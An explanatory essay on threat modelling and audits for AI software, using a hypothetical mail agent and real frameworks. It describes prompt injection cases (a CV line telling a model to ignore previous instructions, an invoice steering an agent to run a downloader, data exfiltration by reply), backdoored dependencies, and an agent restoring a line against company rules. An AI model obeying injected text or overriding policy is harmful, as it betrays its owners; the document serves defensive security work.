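# Threat modelling and independent security audit as assurance for AI software

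## Three kinds of evidence about the security of AI software

AI software is software that runs or calls a machine-learning model, together with its code, prompts, tools, settings and dependencies. It includes coding assistants, model servers (programs that load a model and answer requests) and agents (programs that let a model choose actions and then carry them out). People give such software access to their source code, mail and command line, and very few of them can check whether that is wise. Buyers of complicated computer systems have long been in this position. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains formal evaluation schemes, such as the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of computer products, as a response to this problem. These schemes give buyers structured evidence from a third party in place of an understanding that no buyer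 could reach alone.

Projects that build AI software mostly offer their users three kinds of evidence. A threat model is a written account of what a system protects and from whom, the assumptions and controls it relies on, and what it leaves unprotected. In an independent security audit, a competent outside party examines a stated version and scope and reports its own findings. Release evidence is the set of records a project produces for one release, such as test results, scan reports, signatures and build records.

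### A mail agent about to release version 2.0

A few volunteers maintain a hypothetical open-source program called the mail agent. It reads its owner's inbox and answers routine messages. It also runs shell commands, so it can give the operating system any instruction the owner could type, including one to delete every file. For each decision, it sends text over the internet to a model that a company hosts and acts on the reply. It logs the messages it reads and the commands it runs, and owners tend to paste those logs into public bug reports when something breaks. Version 2.0, the first version that opens attachments, is ready to publish, and a careful stranger wants to know whether to install it.

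### Claim, argument, evidence

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated security claim is true, based on evidence that others can examine. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition, adapted from an international standard, of "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. According to a note to that definition, assurance is typically relative to a set of specific claims. "Nobody but the owner can cause the mail agent to run a shell command" is specific enough for a person to support or refute, while "the mail agent is secure" is too vague.

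The same NIST glossary also defines a much more demanding notion, *System Assurance*, which requires confidence that the system is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or by accident, at any time in its life. It is hard to see what evidence would establish that for a sizeable program, so a project that wants to offer evidence has to claim something narrower.

The scheme for connecting claims to evidence comes from safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the "structured safety case" to the 1970s, when engineers first had to argue how a system's design and the checks on it combined to make it safe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) applies the scheme to AI. Claims are assertions put forward for general acceptance, typically about a property of the system. Evidence is the basis for justifying a claim, and an argument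 links the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim that someone asserts as true without justification. An assurance case sets out this whole structure for one system, and the definition in NIST's *assurance case* requires the assumptions to be explicit. *Evidence of Assurance*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compares a security assurance case to a legal case because persuasive argument matters a great deal in both, but credibility ultimately rests on the evidence.

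The argument for the claim about the mail agent's shell commands might be that the program asks the owner to approve each command in a window the model cannot operate, and that no other part of the code can start a shell. The evidence would then be tests in which unapproved commands fail, plus a reviewer's search of the code for other ways to reach the shell. One assumption is that no attacker already controls the owner's computer. Another, easier to overlook, is that the owner reads each command before approving it, which someone who approves forty commands a day may not do.

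How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on whether it would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is then:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The result is near 1 for evidence that strongly favours the claim, near 0 for evidence that fits the claim and its negation equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether a test's outcome is correct. Engineers validated the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed a little. Without further information about what changed, Bloomfield and Rushby set the measure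 at zero and call the evidence worthless for the new version.

The mail agent can have the same problem. Suppose its maintainers sent 200 hostile messages to version 1.9 and none produced a command. That record would be the same whether version 2.0 is sound or has a flaw that lets a booby-trapped attachment get around the approval window, because 1.9 never opened attachments. The record is therefore no evidence that 2.0 is free of that flaw. Now suppose the maintainers send hostile attachments to 2.0 itself, and that a sound agent would pass this test with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. A pass then scores (0.95 − 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.2), or about 0.65. These probabilities are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually advise using numbers; "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough.

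An assurance case can fail in two ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence too weak to support the claim, as with the tests on version 1.9. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bug report from an owner whose agent ran a command that no one approved. People who build a case for their own system are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to miss both. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that they usually come in only periodically and mostly towards the end.

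### Vulnerabilities, boundaries and tests

The most common definition in NIST's entry for *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This includes procedures, so a maintainer who keeps the project's publishing password in a shared document has created a vulnerability without changing any code. A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit or detect an attack, such as the mail agent's approval window.

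A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models that companies offer as cloud services and identified five such boundaries. Three of them matter most for the mail agent. One is between the customer and the company that hosts the model, and another is between that company and its suppliers of data and software. The third is within the prompt, the text sent to the model, where the developer's instructions appear alongside the owner's request and a stranger's e-mail.

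NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something such as an application or a piece of data. In practice, a team lists who might attack each part of the system.

A reader who sees only the word "audit" cannot tell whether the audit was internal or external. The fullest definition under NIST's *audit* describes a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against criteria. A note to the definition allows for both external audits and internal ones, which an organisation conducts itself or has an external party conduct on its behalf. NIST's *security audit* adds that the purposes are to judge whether a system's controls are adequate, check compliance with security policy, detect breaches and recommend changes. Auditors report each weakness as a finding,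 usually with a severity and a recommended fix.

Penetration testing is narrower. NIST's *penetration testing* gives definitions in which assessors try to get past a system's security features, typically under specific constraints, which might be two weeks of work or a ban on touching the live service. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as organised testing of an AI system to uncover its weaknesses, often in a controlled setting and alongside AI developers. Neither term requires an outsider, so the mail agent's own maintainers could do both over a weekend and use both terms accurately.

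Automated tools produce most release evidence. For version 2.0, it might include test suite results, a scan of the dependencies for known vulnerabilities, a redaction check for secrets and personal data left in the sample logs that ship with the program, and build provenance, a signed record of the source and build process that produced a file.

### Why AI software is harder to vouch for

All of this vocabulary predates language models or adapts easily to them, but the difficulty is what the evidence has to cover. Dykstra describes a shift from deterministic software, whose logic an analyst can trace, to statistical systems, whose behaviour an analyst can only characterise. Prompts, learned parameters and retrieved text all shape what the program does, though none is code in the usual sense.

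The best-known consequence is prompt injection, where material a model reads contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, but parameterised queries prevent it by keeping data and instructions apart, so the database engine never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Zhou and colleagues likewise observe that, of their five boundaries, only the one inside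 the prompt has no enforcement point in current models.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that outsiders always have some chance of misleading. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text make attacks less likely to succeed, but the article puts more weight on limiting the damage with ordinary, non-AI safeguards. David C favours a rule that a model handling a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the mail agent from running any command while its input includes a stranger's message, which would make the agent much less useful.

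An agent can also cause harm without running commands. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (June 2026), a report on a survey by the software-security community OWASP, practitioners rely on the researcher Simon Willison's heuristic that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside can leak that data after a single injected prompt. The mail agent needs all three to do its job. A stranger could email it a request to reply with last month's bank statements. If the agent complied, the approval window would not appear, because a reply is not a shell command, and the claim about commands would still be true.

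A hosted model may also answer the same input differently each time, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Suppose a hostile message makes the mail agent leak information in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the maintainers try it 20 times, they have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no leak. They would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who can send 100 such messages has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

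*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a pass mark can hide. In 456 recorded runs of customer-service agents from a telecom benchmark, the benchmark's outcome-based scoring failed 231. Adding a check against company rules, a check on whether the agent's reasons still held, and a monitor designed to predict failure raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In one run that the benchmark passed, the agent had read that a line's contract was over and restored the line anyway. Huang does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as evidence of compliance, because they may contain failures that none of the checks looked for.

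Some claims are not subject to this uncertainty. Huang also describes an execution gate, which is ordinary code that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. If every relevant call goes through the gate, the prohibition holds on every run. The mail agent's approval window is such a gate, so the claim about shell commands is far easier to support than any claim about how the model will respond to a hostile message.

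Huang defines a deployment as the model together with its configuration, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that a change to any of these may change the runs. Only some of them are in the mail agent's repository. If the hosting company replaces its model, the maintainers' code stays the same and the signature on the 2.0 download still verifies, but the agent may treat hostile mail differently. The owner may not be able to find out about the change. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who buys access through a reseller or gateway cannot verify which model is answering unless someone adds a mechanism for it, and that customers cannot on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

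Dependencies and frequent releases make matters worse, though neither problem is unique to AI. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a backdoored version of LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach their models, stayed on the public Python package index for three hours. People and machines downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in that period. Of the 53 agent projects in OWASP's survey, seven released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A three-week audit of that project would finish about sixty releases behind.

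### What the stranger can ask

Each kind of evidence answers its own question about the mail agent, and someone different is in a position to answer it.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Question it answers for the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The maintainers | What do they claim that the agent protects, and from whom? What do they assume about the owner, the hosted model and the company behind it? |
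| Independent security audit | An outside party | Which weaknesses did a competent outsider find, in which version and which parts of the agent? |
| Release evidence | The maintainers' build and test systems | What did the maintainers test on this build of 2.0, and what was the result? |

The answers are not always independent. In Huang's telecom runs, the predictive monitor and the benchmark's scoring flagged the same 161 runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. Huang attributes the excess to shared labels and does not count it as independent confirmation. Similarly, an auditor's findings could agree with the maintainers' test suite because both rely on the list of likely attackers in the mail agent's threat model.

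## How a threat model is built and what it establishes

Adam Shostack, who formerly headed threat modelling in Microsoft's secure-development programme, organises the work around four questions in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the last question is whether the team did a good enough job, which is a more realistic standard because no team can show that it has thought of everything.

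The mail agent's maintainers describe what they are working on by listing what is worth protecting, diagramming how data moves and marking where trust changes. They name attackers and list threats to find out what can go wrong. They then assign a control to each threat and record what stays unprotected. Judging whether they did a good job is much harder, and researchers have measured only parts of it.

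### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

An asset is anything an attacker would want or could damage. For the mail agent, this includes the contents of the inbox, the ability to send mail in the owner's name, every file the owner's account can reach, the key used to pay for the hosted model, and the logs. It also includes the maintainers' publishing password, since anyone who has it can ship a fake version 2.0 to every owner.

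The next step is to draw a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The mail agent has three outside parties (people who send mail, the owner, and the company's hosted model), three processes (the main program, the approval window and the shell) and two stores (the inbox and the log). Eleven flows connect them, including the prompt sent to the model and the proposed command it returns.

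A diagram can be accurate but have too little detail to reveal many threats. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a software company's guide for its own staff, gives the example of a diagram showing only that a program in a customer's computing cluster "talks to" GitLab. A fuller diagram includes the servers in between, and GitLab uses it to ask whether one customer's program could impersonate another's.

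Ordinary architecture diagrams seldom show trust boundaries, so the team has to find them by asking who controls each part. The mail agent has boundaries inside the prompt, between the agent and the hosting company, and where the model's reply reaches the owner's shell. Another, which is easy to miss, lies between the log on the owner's computer and the public bug tracker. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure for AI agents, has modellers check each crossing for authentication, authorisation, input validation, encryption, limits on abuse and logging. They also note where the system accepts something without checking it, as the mail agent does when it treats the model's reply as reflecting what the owner wants.

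Not everyone would begin with assets. *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) criticises a chatbot's threat model for a small web program, which began with "assets at risk" and "likely attackers". The model listed the integrity of the host "via unsafe object deserialization" as an asset, although unsafe deserialization is a way of breaking in. The list mixed targets, attack routes and consequences, so developers would have had trouble acting on it. Drawing a diagram early prevents much of this confusion, because each asset must then be placed in a data store or on a data flow.

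### Attackers, threats and STRIDE

A useful description of an attacker mostly lists what the attacker can do. A stranger can send the mail agent any number of messages with any content, but cannot read the inbox or touch the computer. Someone who has taken over a friend's mail account can do the same from an address the owner trusts. An intruder at the hosting company can read every prompt and write any reply. The maintainers leave out malware already running on the owner's computer, because it could press the approval button itself, and they record this exclusion as an assumption.

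The MAESTRO procedure adds to the list an agent that an injected instruction has subverted. This matters for the mail agent because, once subverted, it has all the access that the stranger lacks.

In Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, a threat is an action that can cause harm. STRIDE, a technique from Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories and takes its name from their initials:

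- **Spoofing** is posing as another person or program. A stranger forges the address of the owner's accountant.
- **Tampering** is changing data or code without permission. Someone alters the 2.0 download on its way to the owner.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when no record can settle the matter. An owner insists that they never approved a command.
- **Information disclosure** is exposing data to people who have no right to it. Bank statements turn up in a log attached to a public bug report.
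- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable. A sender floods the inbox until the owner's allowance with the hosting company runs out.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers that the system should withhold. A stranger gets a command to run on the owner's computer.

The method goes through the diagram element by element. In the version that Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation, flows and stores to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes to all six categories. For the mail agent, that makes (3 × 2) + (11 × 3) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 6), or 63 pairs of element and category. Each pair leads to a checklist of concrete threats, and the team discards those that its assumptions rule out. To save work, the team can treat similar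 elements as one, so a single entry about eavesdropping covers every flow of the same type.

### What MAESTRO and ATLAS add

Ken Huang (2025) argues in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE is a good starting point but leaves out data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), the unpredictable choices of autonomous agents, and interactions between agents. His alternative, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. Modellers look for threats in each layer, then for attacks that span several layers.

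STRIDE's categories are broad enough to cover many of these threats. A shell command triggered by an injected instruction, for example, is elevation of privilege. MAESTRO's layers help by directing attention to parts of the system that a modeller used to ordinary software might overlook. Huang's threats for the observability layer include sensitive information leaking through logs, as happens when the mail agent's owners paste logs into bug reports. MAESTRO also lists an attack that combines overloading the human reviewer with manipulating that person's trust, and an owner who approves forty commands a day is vulnerable to it.

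MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of adversarial tactics and techniques against AI-enabled systems (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, 2026). It does not prescribe a procedure, but a modeller who has written "a stranger's text steers the model" can look up methods an attacker might use. Shostack, in *Why PHANTOM-B?*, praises the depth of ATLAS but thinks it suits thorough research better than a team with a deadline. His 2026 alternative is a mnemonic for eight threats specific to language models, which he says a team can apply in under an hour. He sells training in threat modelling, and his announcement gives no figures on how many threats teams find with the mnemonic.

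### From a hostile message to a shell command

Suppose a stranger sends the mail agent an invoice as an attachment. Its third page contains an instruction to run a command that supposedly updates the document viewer but actually downloads and starts a program from the stranger's server. The agent sends the text of the invoice to the hosted model in a prompt, and the model replies with the command. The agent passes the command to the approval window, the owner clicks "approve", and the shell runs it with all of the owner's rights.

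Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, written for software that checks agents' actions against policies, rates the boundary between an agent and its tools as the riskiest one for execution. The reply that crosses it comes from a model the maintainers chose, but a stranger may in effect have written it. The maintainers therefore have to treat every reply as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the prompt. Going through the six categories at this boundary gives them these rows:

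| Category | Threat | Control | Left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Text in an attachment changes what the model does, and it proposes the stranger's command. | Markers around all text from outside. | Some hostile instructions will still work. |
| Spoofing | The command arrives with a false description, so it looks like routine maintenance. | The window shows the whole command and names the message the model had just read. It never shows the model's own description. | Owners who approve without reading. |
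| Elevation of privilege | The code that opens attachments starts a shell without going through the window. | Only one function may start a shell, and a test fails if any other code does. | Flaws in outside libraries that convert attachments. |
| Denial of service | Hundreds of messages each provoke a request, until the owner approves everything or gives up on the agent. | After five requests in an hour the agent stops and warns the owner. | A sender can stop the agent on purpose. |
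| Repudiation | After a harmful command, nobody can tell which message led to it. | The log records the message, the command and the owner's decision. | An approved command can erase the log. |
| Information disclosure | An approved command prints a private file, and the agent includes the output in its next prompt. | The window warns that the hosting company will receive the output. | The company sees whatever the owner lets through. |

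*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, recommends that each entry identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and be specific to the system. "An attacker may tamper with data" does none of this. GitLab also recommends that each threat have its own issue in the project's tracker, with a responsible person and a due date. Otherwise, the controls listed in the threat model may never be implemented.

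Filling in the last column takes some honesty, because it shows both attackers and users where the software is weak. The MAESTRO procedure requires a named person to own each risk that a team accepts or postpones, and to review it on a schedule. Microsoft's list of remaining risks for its toolkit includes human approvers who make unsafe decisions under time pressure, much like the mail agent's owners.

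### What a reader can rely on

The careful stranger learns from this document which version and parts of the mail agent the maintainers considered and what they assume. The maintainers promise that no command reaches the shell unless the owner has approved it in the window, but they promise nothing about what the model will propose. Someone who keeps an employer's files on the same computer might decide from the last column alone not to install the agent.

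The threat model also gives everyone a basis for judging bug reports. Suppose three reports arrive. In the first, a hostile e-mail got the model to propose deleting every file, and the approval window appeared as it should. The threat model already lists this case, so the report is at most a reason to improve the markers. In the second, an attachment's file name started a shell without the window appearing. This breaks the central promise and needs an urgent fix. In the third, malware clicked "approve", which falls outside the stated assumptions. Without a threat model, the maintainers and the people reporting bugs would have to argue about each case from scratch.

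A threat model does not show that the controls exist. Under the MAESTRO procedure, analysts who cannot see the source code must count every control as "Planned" unless a vendor's attestation or an outside audit shows that it is in place. Even a control that exists may be switched off. A default installation of Microsoft's toolkit allows every action if no policy files are loaded. A developer can also import the governance module without configuring it and wrongly believe that the agent is under control. Microsoft credits an outside security firm, Periculo, with identifying these gaps.

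The document also does not show that a control works. The mail agent's table contains a test that fails if other code starts a shell, but a reader needs the result of that test on version 2.0 to know whether the control holds. The document cannot show that its list of threats is complete either, and there are measurements of how complete such lists are.

### How many threats people find

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 final-year master's students in computer science. At that point, Microsoft had never published figures on the method's effectiveness. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. They had lectures on the method and a catalogue of threats. Two security experts marked the results independently.

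The average team spent 25 person-hours and found 21 valid threats, but also listed about five wrong ones and missed about 39. Precision, the share of listed threats that were correct, averaged 0.81, while recall, the share of existing threats that a team found, averaged only 0.36. The number of missed threats varied widely, from 2 for one team to 52 for another. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. In the third year, four new teams analysed a version with login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, though only one expert marked their work.

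These numbers probably don't apply directly to the mail agent, because the modellers were students who all worked on the same system. Scandariato and colleagues also counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue, so threats missing from it did not affect the score. Recall measured this way could overstate the share of threats found in software that contains a language model.

Because recall is low, a threat's absence from a threat model is only weak evidence that the threat does not apply. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring the strength of evidence as (p − q) / (p + q). Here p is the probability that a team leaves out a threat that does not apply, which is close to 1, and q is the probability that it leaves out one that does. The average student team left out about 64% of the threats that applied, so q is 0.64 and the result is about 0.22.

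The exercise was still useful to the students. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams had to write requirements for authentication, and all four assumed some form of it was in place. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because it comes from four teams with no control group.

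### Threat models drafted by language models

Adamov and colleagues used two deliberately vulnerable applications instead of relying on experts' lists. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer-support assistant, has 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the GPT-5 model together with threat catalogues such as STRIDE and ATLAS, and to the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE and no language model. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

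At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The 65 includes a merged result for VulnBank, where one run covered 54 flaws, another covered 52, and the two together covered 58. The gap between the tools was widest in the AI assistant, where ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws and Microsoft's tool covered none. This supports Huang's complaint that STRIDE alone does not lead modellers to threats specific to AI.

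The comparison favours the researchers' own tool in that Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, because they regard a threat with no matching flaw as still valid. A tool that listed every threat it could generate would therefore score very well. Without a count of false positives, nobody can work out how strong the evidence is when ThreMoLIA does not list a threat, since p in the measure above depends on how often the tool lists threats that do not apply. GPT-5 may also have seen the two applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

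LLM tools have done less well in tests against human modellers. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools did poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts identified. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, presented in September 2025, reports a test of o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested plausible threats, including some not on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

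These results probably do not contradict the high score on VulnBank. Deliberately vulnerable applications mostly contain well-known kinds of flaw, whereas an expert's list of threats to a biometric system is likely to include some that depend on details of its design.

Sorting threats is a narrower task than finding them, and models have made mistakes at it too. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to 5G telephone networks into STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tried 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough to make them reliable for threat modelling. Newer models may do better on all of these tests.

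GitLab now has an AI agent draft its threat models and tells staff to select at least Claude Opus 5, because smaller models cover noticeably fewer threats. The team that built the feature must then compare the draft with how the feature works, remove false threats and add missing ones, before the company's security staff review the result. That team needs to know some threat modelling itself, because a chatbot's answer can be just credible enough to convince a non-expert, as it was in the Shostack post.

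### An outside threat model for Super Tanks

Outsiders can write threat models too. Super Tanks is an open-source program that sits between AI agents and their tools and checks each action before it happens. Its maintainers commissioned the security firm 7ASecurity to examine it, and the firm wrote the *Lightweight Threat Model* (2026). Two senior auditors with access to the documentation and source code did the work in June 2026. It took them 1.35 person-days, or about eleven hours, including preparation and writing. That is less than half the time the average student team spent.

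The auditors reviewed version 3.2 at one specific commit (a recorded state of the source code). They covered the core security architecture, the project's published threat model and its mapping of controls to OWASP's top ten risks for agents. They confirmed some points in the source but ran no attacks, and 7ASecurity states that this was not a penetration test. They judged the architecture credible and described seven threats, each with attack scenarios, recommendations and remaining risk. They rated three as high: prompt injection, ways around the checkpoint that every tool call should pass through, and harmful code that gets past the program's code scanner.

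The auditors' first main recommendation is to run each execution in a sandbox, because Super Tanks scans code that agents propose but runs approved code with the full rights of the installation. They also recommend separate keys for protecting the audit log and proving agents' identities. The first key is currently derived from the second, so a thief who steals one file can impersonate agents and weaken the evidence of the impersonation. They want tamper-evident records for approvals as well. They ask the maintainers to sign the files used for integrity checks with a key kept outside the running system, because an attacker who can write to the disk could otherwise change a protected file and its checksum together. They also ask the maintainers to keep the public security documents up to date with the code.

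Some of these points would be hard to find without reading the source. The auditors could not examine some tools or the program's full runtime entry point, because these are not in the open-source release. They also started from the project's own threat model and risk register, so their list is not wholly independent of the maintainers' own thinking.

In the announcement by 7ASecurity (2026), William Park, the founder of the company behind Super Tanks, says that an independent threat model "isn't a stamp of approval" and calls it a map of where to look. 7ASecurity recommends a more thorough review, ideally with a full audit of the source code, once the maintainers have dealt with the weaknesses.

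## Keeping a threat model true as the software changes

The mail agent's threat model depends on the promise that no command reaches the shell unless the owner has approved it in the window. Suppose owners get tired of approving the same backup every morning, so version 2.1 adds a button labelled "always allow this program". Once an owner clicks it for the backup program, the agent runs any command that starts with that program's name without showing the window, even if the command came from a stranger's attachment. The maintainers changed a few lines of interface code but not the function that starts the shell, so their test that no other code can start a shell still passes. Unless someone edits the threat model, its central promise is false once 2.1 ships.

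Help Net Security describes a similar vulnerability in Cursor, a coding assistant, that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which its agent ran commands. Harmless-looking commands on the pre-approved list, such as `git branch`, could then do whatever the attacker wanted. The list made the attack easier because nobody had to approve those commands.

Projects that release often have many chances to make this kind of mistake. One project in OWASP's 2026 survey, trycua/cua, averaged a release every eight hours. If it reviewed its threat model once a quarter, about 270 releases would go out between reviews. Even if only one release in a hundred made part of the document false, the chance of at least one such release in a quarter would be about 93%.

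A threat model can also become outdated when a third party releases a new version. Help Net Security reports that the publisher of postmark-mcp, an add-on for agents, shipped fifteen clean versions and then added a single line that sent data out. A threat model written before that change could have listed the add-on as trusted, and no reviewer would have found anything wrong with that.

### Apache Magpie's claims and disclaimers

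Maintaining a threat model means tying it to a stated version of the software and revising it when stated events occur. The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026) shows how much bookkeeping this takes. Magpie is a set of prompts and small programs that open-source maintainers use with an agent, such as Claude Code, to work through security reports, review proposed changes and prepare releases. Like the mail agent, it reads messages from strangers and can act on its user's accounts. Many of the reports it handles describe unfixed vulnerabilities, so a leak could do a lot of damage.

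The first version of the threat model, from May 2026, covered only the parts of the project that deal with security reports. In late October the maintainers extended it to the whole project. In November a member of the project's management committee answered eleven open questions after checking each answer against the code.

The result contains 36 claims and 17 disclaimers. A claim is a promise with its conditions, the symptom of a violation, and a severity. One claim, for example, is that Magpie creates e-mail drafts and never sends them. Sending a message would be a high-severity violation. A disclaimer describes a protection that users might expect but do not get. Magpie's agent-guard program checks certain commands before they run, and a user could easily mistake it for a sandbox. According to the disclaimer, it does nothing about a command that reads the user's private SSH keys, and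 it lets commands through when one of its own checks crashes.

Each claim also carries a tag for its source. "Documented" means that the maintainers stated the property in a file, which the tag cites by path and section. "Maintainer", followed by a month, means that a committee member confirmed it on the record. Two weaker tags are "assumption", for a cautious default that nobody has ratified, and "inferred", for something a person concluded from the code. In the November version, 27 claims are tagged "documented", 9 are tagged "maintainer", and none has a weaker tag. All 17 disclaimers are documented.

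The tag "documented" shows only that a maintainer wrote a claim down, whereas a test that tries to break the property would give evidence about the software. One documented claim is that a project's own settings cannot weaken Magpie's safety rules, because Magpie ignores any setting that conflicts with them. But in the section on trust boundaries, the maintainers note that the language model applies this rule when it interprets the settings, that no code does, and that they don't guarantee the model follows its instructions. Someone who looked only at the tag would greatly overestimate how reliably the property holds.

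The "maintainer" tag may be stronger evidence here, since the committee member looked at the code before answering. Some claims became narrower as a result. For example, the maintainers now promise that eight named tools send passwords and tokens only over verified encrypted connections, and never forward them when a server redirects the tool to another site. Their target is to extend this rule to every adapter (a program that connects Magpie to an outside service).

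### A development commit and an old release

The header ties the threat model to commit 7d31a723d on the development branch, which is version 0.9.0.dev, but the last release is 0.1.0. Someone who installed that release is therefore running different software from what the threat model describes, and some of the threat model's claims may depend on code that the release lacks. For example, Magpie's developers have fixed a bug that forwarded a token after a redirect, but the threat model does not show whether 0.1.0 came out before or after the fix.

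A user of 0.1.0 can treat the 36 claims as a description of what the next release will probably offer, and ask the maintainers which of them already hold. The disclaimers are somewhat more likely to apply to 0.1.0, since a protection missing from the newer code was probably missing from the older code too. The development branch is closer to the software that the document describes, although it keeps changing. Magpie also uses the latest development versions of two helper servers instead of pinned versions, so part of the system can change without any commit to Magpie.

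### What forces a revision

Magpie's maintainers must revise the threat model when the software changes in ways such as a new adapter or install method, a change in what runs outside the sandbox, or an edit to the shared security settings or the list of approved language models. They must also revise it if a bug report fits nowhere in it, or if someone closes a report based on an unratified claim. A pre-release audit or a quarterly red-team exercise also triggers a revision.

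A trigger works only if its event happens, and according to the appendix that the maintainers kept from the May version, nobody had yet scheduled the quarterly exercise. A change to the language model itself is also not a trigger unless it affects the list of approved models.

The maintainers also publish their unsettled questions, and three remain. Changes can currently enter the development branch without a second person's approval, so an unreviewed malicious change stays on the list of threats. The promise about tokens and redirects does not yet cover every adapter, and neither does a similar rule about whose comments Magpie's tools may trust. Magpie can also have other companies' models review a change, and some of these reviewers can read files outside the folder they are given. The maintainers have not decided whether to prevent this or disclaim it.

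### The flood of AI-written reports

The document's 19-section structure comes from a rubric that Alpha-Omega publishes. Alpha-Omega funds open-source security work and has awarded more than $20 million in grants, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation. The rubric starts with the version, status and sources of claims, then covers scope, trust boundaries, configurations, inputs, outputs, dependencies and attackers. It next covers the claimed and disclaimed properties, what users must do for themselves, common misuses, and reports that the project has already judged not to be bugs. Revision triggers, the possible verdicts on a report and open questions come near the end.

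Magpie's May version was built around STRIDE tables, which the maintainers keep in the appendix. A STRIDE row describes how someone might attack the system, but a person with a bug report needs to know whether the maintainers ever promised that the reported problem could not happen. The rubric includes lists of claimed and disclaimed properties so that people can check this.

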